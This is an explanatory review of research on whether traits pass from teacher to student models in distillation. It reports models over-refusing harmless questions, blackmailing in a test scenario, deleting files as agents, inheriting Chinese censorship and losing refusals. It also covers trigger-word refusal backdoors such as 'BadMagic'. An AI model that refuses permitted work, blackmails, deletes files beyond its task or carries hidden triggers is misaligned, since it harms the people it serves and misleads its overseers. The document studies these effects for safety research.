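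They kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher, the model that answered them. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed neither the date confusion nor the blackmail. They made four datasets from these prompts. One used the answers already in Olmo's training data, which two other open models had written, and the other three used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 respectively. Then they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset. A trait that came from pretraining should appear in all four fine-tuned models, and one that came from the prompts should appear in all or none. Only a trait that came from the answers should depend on the teacher.

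Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's data, Kimi or GLM. In general, the more a teacher showed a trait, the more its students did. But students were less confused about dates than their teachers and more prone to blackmail, so they weren't copying by a fixed amount. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

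The student trained on Olmo's data noticed the chance to blackmail only slightly less often than the other students, but when it noticed, it was the least likely to blackmail. A lack of capability therefore doesn't explain its low blackmail rate.

The team then mixed the Gemini and Olmo answers. As they raised Gemini's share at random, date confusion rose roughly in proportion, while blackmail appeared at a smaller share. Next they chose which answers to swap. The student showed date confusion when it was trained on Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the sources were reversed. Blackmail depended in the same way on the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Yet deleting these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

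A student trained on Olmo's answers also blackmailed more often when Gemini's answers replaced Olmo's for just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset made for safety training. One of the two models had refused each of these prompts. Examples collected because they contain refusals can therefore make a model less safe in other ways.

### An open replication

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights, which is evidence against subliminal learning through shared weights. But both come from Google and may share a lot of training data. An independent researcher removed this doubt by repeating the experiment with open models from different companies, using 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as Olmo's training data.

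The teacher for blackmail was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails essentially every time in a version of the same test. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which did so in 7 of 150 trials before training and 116 of 450 afterwards. The inheritance ratio is

$$r = \frac{25.8 - 4.7}{100 - 4.7} \approx 0.22.$$

The table adds the two attempts to prevent the transfer. Each changed only the 844 prompts that involved role-play, about 4% of the total.

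| Training data | Blackmail rate (%) | Inheritance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | – |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8 | 0.22 |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7 | 0.04 |

Deleting the answers did not reduce the increase, but replacing them removed about four-fifths of it. The remaining 4 points could be chance, because the starting rate is based on only 150 trials.

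The same teacher had no such effect on the pretrained version of Qwen3.5 9B, which blackmailed in 0% to 1% of trials after training. That student engaged with the scenario, but in one transcript it set the compromising emails aside as personal. It is unclear why Nemotron was more susceptible. Its earlier chat training might have made it better at acting in such a scenario, but the transcripts don't clearly support that explanation.

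Censorship transferred much more strongly. Qwen3.5 9B, now as the teacher, denies about 44% of documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers, it denied about 35%, a ratio of roughly 0.79, even though a classifier had removed every answer that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects (only 4 in 20,000). Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may transmit the tendency to deny these facts.

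Replacement answers also helped here. The rate rose to 48% when the researcher added 660 questions about China with Qwen's own answers, but fell to around 5% when the same questions came with honest answers from a Gemma model.

### Why replacing answers works when deleting them doesn't

Deleting the role-play prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to behave in role-play. The blackmail test is itself a kind of role-play, so the student extrapolates from the remaining answers, all of which Gemma wrote. Replacing the role-play answers instead gives the student examples that counter this extrapolation in the situations closest to the test.

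A small calculation shows how different the two can be. Suppose training works like weighing evidence between two descriptions of the writer, one who throws itself into any role and one who holds back. The student sees 100 ordinary answers, each 1.02 times as likely to come from the first kind of writer, and four role-play answers, each three times as likely to. Starting from even odds, the evidence multiplies to

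$$1.02^{100} \times 3^4 \approx 7.2 \times 81 \approx 587,$$

so the first description has a probability of 99.8%. Deleting the four role-play answers reduces the odds to 7.2, but the probability is still 88%. Replacing them with four that favour the second description just as strongly reduces the odds to $7.2/81 \approx 0.09$, a probability of 8%.

This also suggests why stricter filters help so little. In the replication's experiment on distress, a Qwen student learned from Gemma 3 27B, which readily expresses despair when told it is wrong. After one filtering pass removed about 1,000 of 20,000 answers, the student scored 0.68 out of 10 for distress. Combining several passes removed about twice as many answers, but the student still scored 0.63. Most of the additional answers removed showed only very faint negative emotion, and many more like them probably stayed in the data.

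### Learning to be Claude

According to the persona explanation, a student infers what kind of assistant would write its training data and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. In a separate 2026 experiment that illustrates this, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models, dropped any that named a model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the pretrained Olmo 3 32B identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of replies to questions about its identity. After training on human answers to the same questions, it did so in 2.8%.

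Olmo and Claude come from different developers, so shared weights can't be the cause. The likelier cause is that Olmo's pretraining data contains text by and about Claude, so Olmo has learned Claude's writing style and the name that goes with it. The researchers tested this by having another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. In two of the three students they tried this on, the effect almost disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so that model had picked up something besides style.

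A student may learn to call itself by a careful model's name without acquiring that model's judgement. After this training, a large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies but still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Sonnet 4 had hedged every time. The researchers ran each setup only once, with 20 political questions.

The reverse can happen too. In the distress experiment, removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it showed as much distress as before. If a persona carried the distress, that persona didn't depend on the name.

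### Habits of agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as computer commands. A student agent is trained on records of its teacher's actions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* describes a teacher with a strong tendency to delete files. Its student was trained only on records of apparently safe tasks, with every explicit deletion keyword filtered out. In the most favourable setup, the student's deletion rate reached 100%, compared with a baseline of 5%.

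A second teacher had a milder habit. When a task involved file permissions, it tried the command chmod first, although other commands would have worked. Its students did the same in 30% to 55% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% before distillation. Transfer was strongest from a large model to a small one, which is how companies usually distil models.

A keyword filter is a weak test of whether the data showed the habit. An agent that tends to delete files may also check less before it acts, or choose drastic solutions in general, and the data can show either tendency without the word "delete". This is encouraging for a developer who wants to pass on caution, because an agent's care would also show in the order of its steps.

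### Traces, personas or shared weights

Shared starting weights are the best explanation for how traits pass through lists of numbers. The theorem predicts this transfer, and the transfer largely disappears when the student and teacher start from different models. But shared weights can't explain why Nemotron learned blackmail from Gemma, or why Llama learned censorship from Qwen.

Those cases need something in the data that an unrelated model can learn from. It could be a mild form of the trait, such as an even-handed tone about governments that borders on evasion, or a related habit, such as Gemini's readiness to play a role. Phantom transfer turned out to leave such traces, and the decisive role-play and date prompts fit this explanation well. Under the persona explanation, the student also generalises from the whole pattern to traits that the data doesn't show even mildly. This fits the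 inherited identity, which depended heavily on style.

These two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a student can only infer a persona from traces it leaves in the data. Google DeepMind's results count against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which the student learns a single quality of being Gemini, because distress didn't follow the teacher as the other two traits did. Mild traces and some generalisation are enough to explain most of the transfer between unrelated models. Applying a test like the caveman rewriting to the blackmail data would help show how much transfer is left for personas to explain.

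### Would caution pass in the same way?

The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If the teacher's small change had made it more careful, the same algebra would move the student towards being more careful too. Tang and Yen's experiment comes closest to testing this directly: their student models' attitudes to human harm shifted after training on correct science answers. The other experiments mostly show students becoming worse, which doesn't establish that a careful teacher would improve a reckless student by as much.

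A company that wants a student to pick up traits not shown in the data can make this more likely by starting the student from the teacher's base model and training it on the teacher's output probabilities. This works for a specialised copy of a model, but a smaller student has different weights and depends on what is visible in the text. The company would still have to measure the result, because the outcome varied so much with the student and the training method.

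Careless imitators usually start from a different model and may combine answers from several teachers. In Google DeepMind's mixtures, date confusion fell roughly as Gemini's share of the data fell, and caution might fade in the same way. It could fade much faster if the other teachers happened to supply the decisive examples, since answers to 4% of the prompts were enough to undo most of the blackmail transfer. An unwilling imitator could do this on purpose, and one who knew which trait to suppress could also limit it during training. Liu and colleagues did so, reducing malicious replies from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss on the main task.

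The clearest improvement in any of these experiments came from the 660 honest answers about China, which openly demonstrated honesty on the subjects where the student had learned to lie. A developer who wants students to inherit caution would probably do better to include examples of it in the situations where it matters than to rely on a careful teacher's style to pass it on.

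## Do refusals carry over when a student copies a teacher?

A student that learns from a teacher's text usually picks up refusals only if the text contains them. Even then, the result depends on how clear the refusals are and which model the student started from. Training on ordinary answers can also weaken refusals the student already had. Most of the evidence concerns careless imitators, though in two experiments the researchers wanted a safer student.

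### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

The early evidence was encouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Much of the data came from conversations people had shared on the website ShareGPT.

The students copied ChatGPT's manner closely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time, so the inheritance ratio was about 0.97. Factual knowledge didn't transfer in the same way. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31, a ratio of −0.45. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same type raised the score to 27.

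The more ChatGPT text the students trained on, the less toxic their replies to provocative prompts became, so safety improved along with style. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. But a toxicity score doesn't measure how often a model refuses, and a model that has learned to write like a polite assistant may produce less abuse while still answering dangerous questions.

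### The students of DeepSeek's R1

By 2025, distillation was passing on reasoning skill as well as style. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from its R1 model. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety grader, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documented no such stage for the students, so any safety behaviour they learned from R1 had to come from the text R1 generated.

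The comparison is clearest for the largest student, because it started from Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that already had safety training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all three models in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Its R1 student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
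| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on every test. On two of them it was also less safe than R1, so it can't simply have copied R1's level of caution. The training probably damaged refusals that Llama already had. The student's phishing attempts were also more skilful than Llama's, scoring 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61. Yet it refused 4.4% of harmless prompts, compared with Llama's 2.4%, a difference of only five prompts.

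The results in Chinese were more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with chat versions of their base models.

| Model | Refusals, chat version (%) | Refusals, R1 student (%) | Harmful replies, chat version (%) | Harmful replies, R1 student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
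| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Refusal rates hardly changed. Harmful replies became rarer in the students whose chat versions had produced some, but appeared in the two whose chat versions had produced none. On a separate multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, four of the six students scored 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points lower than their chat versions. The Llama 70B student was safer than its chat version in these Chinese conversations but less safe in English. Llama's original training may have covered Chinese poorly, so the student had more to learn from R1's text.

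According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students started from pretrained models, not the chat versions, so the table doesn't give a true before-and-after comparison for at least these two. This makes the result more favourable to inheritance, because both ended up refusing almost as often as models with full chat training. R1's text may have taught them to refuse, though the pretrained models might have declined some of these questions anyway.

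### Teaching a model to refuse on a trigger

It is hard to tell which refusals DeepSeek's students learned from R1 and which they already had. Mansurov and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their teachers a refusal habit that no student could already have had. They fine-tuned each teacher on about 1,000 requests. Half contained a trigger, and the teacher learned to answer those with a fixed refusal sentence. The other half had normal answers. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", two were five-digit numbers, and the fourth was the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the request.

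The students then trained on 3,000 of a teacher's answers to everyday questions or on 3,000 lists of numbers, with no examples of triggered refusals. Some trained on the text alone, while others also trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same text. In a parallel experiment, the teachers had trained on one of two science tests, GPQA or ARC-Challenge, instead of a trigger. The table shows the average change across four students, in percentage points, with the common-word trigger in the last column.

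| Training data | Method | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refusals on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Text | +3.2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Number lists | Probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| Everyday answers | Text | +4.8 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Everyday answers | Probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | +56.8 |

Test knowledge passed through all four channels on average, but refusals passed in quantity through only one. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests containing the common-word trigger. After text distillation on everyday answers, the students refused 0% to 3% of them. After probability distillation on the same answers, they refused 19% to 85.5%. For the best student, a Gemma model, the inheritance ratio was

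$$r = \frac{85.5 - 1.5}{100 - 1.5} \approx 0.85.$$

Probability distillation also passed on the other triggers less well. "BadMagic", for example, produced refusals in 11% to 41.5% of cases. Students trained on text refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests across all triggers and both kinds of data, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation.

The students that learned to refuse rarely repeated the teacher's sentence, and some invented their own reasons. When one was asked for a database query with "BadMagic" inserted in the request, it replied that the word wasn't valid in the query language. An auditor could easily mistake this reply for a sensible check on the input.

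The evidence on test knowledge is weaker than it looks from the averages. The smallest student's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points when it learned from number lists written by a teacher trained on GPQA, and by 2.0 points when the teacher hadn't been trained on it. On a test set of 198 questions, that is a difference of only three questions. The same comparison on ARC-Challenge gave a much more convincing difference of 8.9 points. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once, but the contrast in refusals is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

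### Why ordinary answers contain so little evidence of refusals

A trigger changes what the teacher writes only when the trigger is present. Let $P_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $P_T$ the teacher's. If the training worked perfectly, then

$$P_T(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ without the trigger}.$$

A student that saw only such requests couldn't learn the refusals by any method of distillation.

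Real training isn't so precise. Suppose it raises the chance that an ordinary reply opens with "I'm sorry" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Among 3,000 written replies, the expected number of apologies rises from 0.3 to 3, a small change that other variation in the replies can easily obscure. Probability distillation instead shows the student the tenfold increase at the start of every reply. The common-word trigger probably transferred best because ordinary questions often contain "name" or "many", so the training data repeatedly included the teacher's response to part of the trigger. Training a model for a science test changes its predictions more broadly, and more of that change appears in the sampled text.

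This explanation also implies that enough text could carry a conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' students did learn some of the French habit from text when they had fifty times as many number lists. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 answers, so their results can't rule out some transfer at the scale of the campaigns Anthropic described.

Agents provide a weaker example of the same contrast. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, general unsafe habits rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, but a policy that depended on a trigger didn't transfer. However, the teacher had learned that policy only weakly.

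### How harmful requests differ from triggers

A student model won't treat "BadMagic" as special unless it is trained to. However, it may already recognise harmful requests, and if so, it can learn to refuse them from very few examples, as the LIMA model did.

In *SafeSteer* (2026), for example, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet students that learned from it by on-policy distillation became safer without refusing harmless requests. A teacher that refuses almost everything can't show a student which requests are harmful, so that distinction must have come from the student itself or from how the researchers set up the training.

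Harm is also a matter of degree, whereas a request either contains "BadMagic" or doesn't. A cautious teacher might add a warning or leave out a detail when answering a question about medicines or network security. A broad collection of answers can therefore give some indication of which requests the teacher would refuse, even if it contains no refusals.

Llama inherited Qwen's censorship from filtered answers, but another experiment found no such transfer. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained a student on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. That teacher refuses politically sensitive questions or answers them in ways more favourable to China. CTGT reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the student didn't inherit this behaviour.

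Two differences could explain the conflict. CTGT's training data was about finance, while the Llama student was trained on a broad mixture that included general political questions. CTGT also started from GPT-OSS, which already had safety training, whereas the Llama student had only been pretrained. CTGT's result still matters because many careless imitators collect narrow data, although a reader of the announcement called the result self-evident for such a narrow subject.

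Tang and Yen deliberately changed their teachers' attitudes to risk while leaving their refusals alone. On one test, the three Qwen teachers complied with between 4.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests, so there was almost no difference between them for a student to inherit. The students' compliance with harmful requests followed no consistent pattern, but this doesn't show that real refusals don't transfer.

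### Copying a teacher that has stopped refusing

König and colleagues changed the teacher's refusals directly. While the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, they shifted its activations $h$ along the refusal direction $v$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same chat model on the answers and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many each model complied with.

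| $\alpha$ | Qwen2.5 teacher | Student | Inheritance ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Student | Inheritance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| −0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Qwen students became less safe as soon as their teacher clearly did. Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly every request. König and colleagues attribute this resistance to Llama's stronger original safety training.

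Training on this text changed the student's refusals, while training on Mansurov and colleagues' text didn't. The difference is probably because the steering here wasn't conditional. It shifted the teacher's activations during every harmless answer, so it could affect the wording throughout. But König and colleagues didn't test steering in a random direction, so some of the loss of refusals might come from training on text by any model with disturbed activations. At the strongest steering setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were also degenerate.

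The ratio of 0.61 measures the spread of unsafety, since these students already refused harmful requests and then partly stopped. The experiment didn't test teaching refusals to a student that lacks them, which could be much harder. The first row of the table is more reassuring, because students that copied an unaltered teacher kept almost all of their refusals. However, those students had the same starting weights as their teacher, and most students trained by careless imitators don't.

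### When training on refusals backfires

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make student models safer by training them on a teacher's refusals. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, most of them designed to elicit harmful replies, and fine-tuned three chat models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave harmful replies to 3.1% of these. The table shows the students' rates.

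| Student | Before (%) | After training on all replies (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the replies made Gemma 16.6 percentage points easier to misuse. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance.

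An AI judge classed 57.2% of the teacher's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which dealt carefully with subjects such as controversial history or unsafe role-play. A student that copies the boundary replies may learn to engage with risky prompts without learning where the teacher would stop.

Removing the boundary replies made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start. For Llama, the inheritance ratio was

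$$r = \frac{5.9 - 12.5}{3.1 - 12.5} \approx 0.70,$$

so text alone can pass on much of a teacher's safety when it shows clear refusals. Gemma still became less safe, so boundary replies can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning also made the students forget some of their earlier training. All three got worse at school mathematics, by 4.6 to 7.8 points, and removing the boundary replies didn't prevent this. The loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training is known as a safety tax.

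Some of a weak student's apparent safety may just be incompetence. Although the training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, Qwen gave fewer unintelligible replies and more harmful ones in those languages after training.

### Refusing the wrong questions

A student can also refuse more often without becoming safer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with chat models from the same families by asking them whether the behaviour in short everyday scenarios was morally wrong. The chat models declined to answer 0.52% of these harmless questions, while the distilled models declined 32%. The distilled models were also less accurate, at 52.5% compared with 59.1%. Models that other developers had fine-tuned directly on reasoning traces declined 82.7%.

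On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones. Models should decline questions about events after their training data ended, but the distilled models declined only 8.2% of them, compared with 24.5% for the chat models. The distilled models did consistently better only on privacy. In the strongest attack, they revealed private details in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the chat models.

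The comparison may overstate the effect of distillation. One of the chat models was an ordinary Qwen model, but DeepSeek built the corresponding student from a version specialised in mathematics. Kini and colleagues also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Small students may have more trouble learning when to refuse, since the much larger Llama student in Zhou and colleagues' tests showed only a slight rise in over-refusal.

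### When refusals transfer

The method of distillation matters most when the data contains no refusals. Students trained on the text of a few thousand ordinary answers learned almost none of a teacher's artificial refusal habit, but those trained on the teacher's probabilities often learned a large part of it. Outsiders rarely get those probabilities, and training on them isn't always safer. Zhang and colleagues' multilingual study cites an anonymous paper in which probability distillation damaged students' safety about 50% more than text distillation did.

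A student can learn to refuse from the teacher's text alone if the data contains plenty of clear refusals. Someone who gathers the general public's conversations with the teacher will probably collect some refusals by accident, as Gudibande and colleagues may have done with ChatGPT, but someone who gathers only coding transcripts probably won't.

Whether the student has more refusals to gain or to lose depends on the model it starts from. A pretrained model can gain refusals from a teacher's text, as two of DeepSeek's students apparently did. A chat model with strong refusals is more likely to lose some, particularly if the imitator trains it only on harmless work. Simple precautions can help an imitator who wants the student to stay safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stayed safer when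 developers fine-tuned them with a plain task prompt and added a safety-oriented prompt only afterwards.

Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "do not transfer" is therefore too strong as a general claim about refusals, but it is a reasonable prediction for a student trained on a narrow set of coding transcripts. Improving the teacher's refusals would help little in that case, because programmers rarely ask for anything the teacher would refuse.

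## Can reasoning traces be written to teach caution along with skill?

Developers can write reasoning traces that teach a model trained on them to refuse harmful requests, if whoever trains the model wants that. The model may lose some reasoning ability or start refusing harmless requests, though. Teaching caution is harder when whoever trains the model is careless about safety, because the caution has to appear in traces of ordinary work. The most promising approach is to make precautions part of solving the task, but nobody seems to have tested it on a model whose developer doesn't want the caution.

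### How much of a refusal happens in the trace?

A reasoning trace is a good place to teach refusals only if what a model writes there affects its decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that it does by holding the trace fixed, which made a model's decision much more consistent.

They then chose prompts where compliance depended heavily on the trace, cut each trace off after successive sentences, and had the model complete each truncated version ten times. In the Llama model distilled from R1, the first few sentences usually determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, compliance averaged 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 after an opening that noted what someone was asking, and 0.98 after one that treated the crime as a problem to work out. The Qwen model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision formed more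 gradually over the trace.

For most prompts the decision seems to come even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal activity of four open reasoning models at the first token of the trace. Given one case that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the probe correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The information appeared in the model's activity just as it finished reading the prompt, and the first word itself predicted almost nothing.

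Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled eight final replies from each partial trace. They measured how undecided the model still was with

$$4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of the replies that were refusals. The value is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of replies agree. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. Some traces appeared to change their mind later, arguing first for refusing and then for complying, or the reverse. But 71% to 92% of these reversals had no significant effect on the reply.

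The two studies are consistent if the trace matters mainly for borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with varying outcomes for their sentence-by-sentence test, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning off, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Reasoning made three of the models comply more and GPT-OSS refuse more on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it didn't help any of them tell the two apart.

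One response is to train the model to make its safety decision before the trace begins. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on one test and from 64.4% to 18.8% on another. Mathematics and science scores stayed about the same or improved, except for a small drop on one competition test.

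### Can a student learn judgement by copying traces?

R1 may be an exception to the finding that reasoning doesn't improve safety decisions. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models in five families, 18 models in all. R1's family was the only one in which reasoning improved the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In a distillation experiment, supervised imitation of R1's traces didn't reproduce the advantage, which needed reinforcement learning.

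The same study distinguishes traces that weigh up a request from traces that merely assess it. Models with either kind did well on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, models that weighed up the request did well and models that merely assessed it failed. A student model that copies the wording of careful traces could easily end up merely assessing requests, because it can learn to write an assessment without learning to act on it.

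*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) is more positive about reasoning. It tested 32 open models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, and credited their ability to reason and reflect. But two of the three were GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had explicitly trained for safety, so the ranking can't show how much of their safety came from reasoning. The study also warns that distillation may systematically weaken safety.

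### Writing safety rules into traces

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method behind much of the later work. The method teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models and reported that they followed the policy very precisely.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps of deliberative alignment. A reasoning model receives a prompt along with the relevant part of the policy, and writes a reasoning trace and a reply. The developer removes the policy from the prompt, filters the examples with a grader and fine-tunes a model on those that remain. Without the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn which rules apply. A round of reinforcement learning often follows. In OpenAI's version, the same model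 can write the traces and learn from them.

Pathmanathan and Huang instead used the method for distillation, with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but a safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student. Even a teacher built on the same base model as its student could teach it poorly. Weak teachers did clearly reduce students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

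When the students gave unsafe replies, their next-token probabilities were unusually close to those of the base model they had started from. The students seem to have learned a new way of reasoning but kept old behaviour that they could still produce. For many of the prompts they failed on, more than half of eight sampled replies were safe. Attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often, on average, when the reply chosen from the eight was the one that left the student's internal activity least like its base model's. A teacher's developer can't control this old behaviour, because whoever imitates the teacher chooses the base model.

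The developer has considerable control over what the teacher writes. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, changed R1's prompt to get it to consider safety in its traces, avoid overthinking and keep the traces consistent with the final reply.

### SafeChain and STAR-1

Two public datasets provide safety reasoning traces that developers can train models to imitate. One of them, *SafeChain* (2025), contains about 40,000 examples covering both harmful and harmless requests. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes the *SafeChain* traces to R1, but *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

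SafeChain sampled five replies per prompt and kept the prompt only if a guard model, a classifier for harmful text, judged all five safe. It then added one of the five, chosen at random, to the dataset. If the model writing the replies answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt is kept with probability $\alpha^5$. A prompt it answers safely nine times in ten has a 59% chance of being kept, but one it answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the difficult prompts, which are the ones a student model has the most to learn from.

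*STAR-1* (2025) is much smaller. A large teacher wrote traces guided by safety policies, and a judge model selected the best 1,000.

*SafeChain* reported that training on its data made two models distilled from R1 safer while preserving their ability in mathematics and coding. Later tests of both datasets gave less consistent results, partly because safety training can damage reasoning.

### The safety tax

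Huang and colleagues gave this damage its name, the safety tax. With $J$ for reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model, on 1,000 harmful requests. They paired the requests either with SafeChain's long traces or with a short fixed trace and an immediate refusal.

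| Model | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain traces | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7.1 points, compared with 30.9 for direct refusals. The direct refusals left the model reasoning worse than it had before any reasoning training. But SafeChain removed only about half of the harmful replies. On another reasoning model, LIMO, its traces lowered the score on graduate-level science questions by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful replies at all.

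Training on SafeChain lowered the score of R1's own 32-billion-parameter student by only 1 point on the same science questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because SafeChain's traces came from a closely related model. Harm also fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Letting the student write its own traces

If unfamiliar traces cause much of the tax, a student might do better with traces it writes itself. A reasoning model that complies with harmful requests can often still identify them as harmful. Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses this ability by adding an instruction to each harmful prompt that labels it harmful and directs the student to refuse. The student writes a trace and a reply, and a guard model discards any unsafe results. The student answers harmless prompts as usual. It then trains on the remaining examples of both kinds, with the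 added instruction removed.

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with the older datasets, using the same low-rank fine-tuning for each. In the table, the figure for harmful replies is an average across three tests, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model declined.

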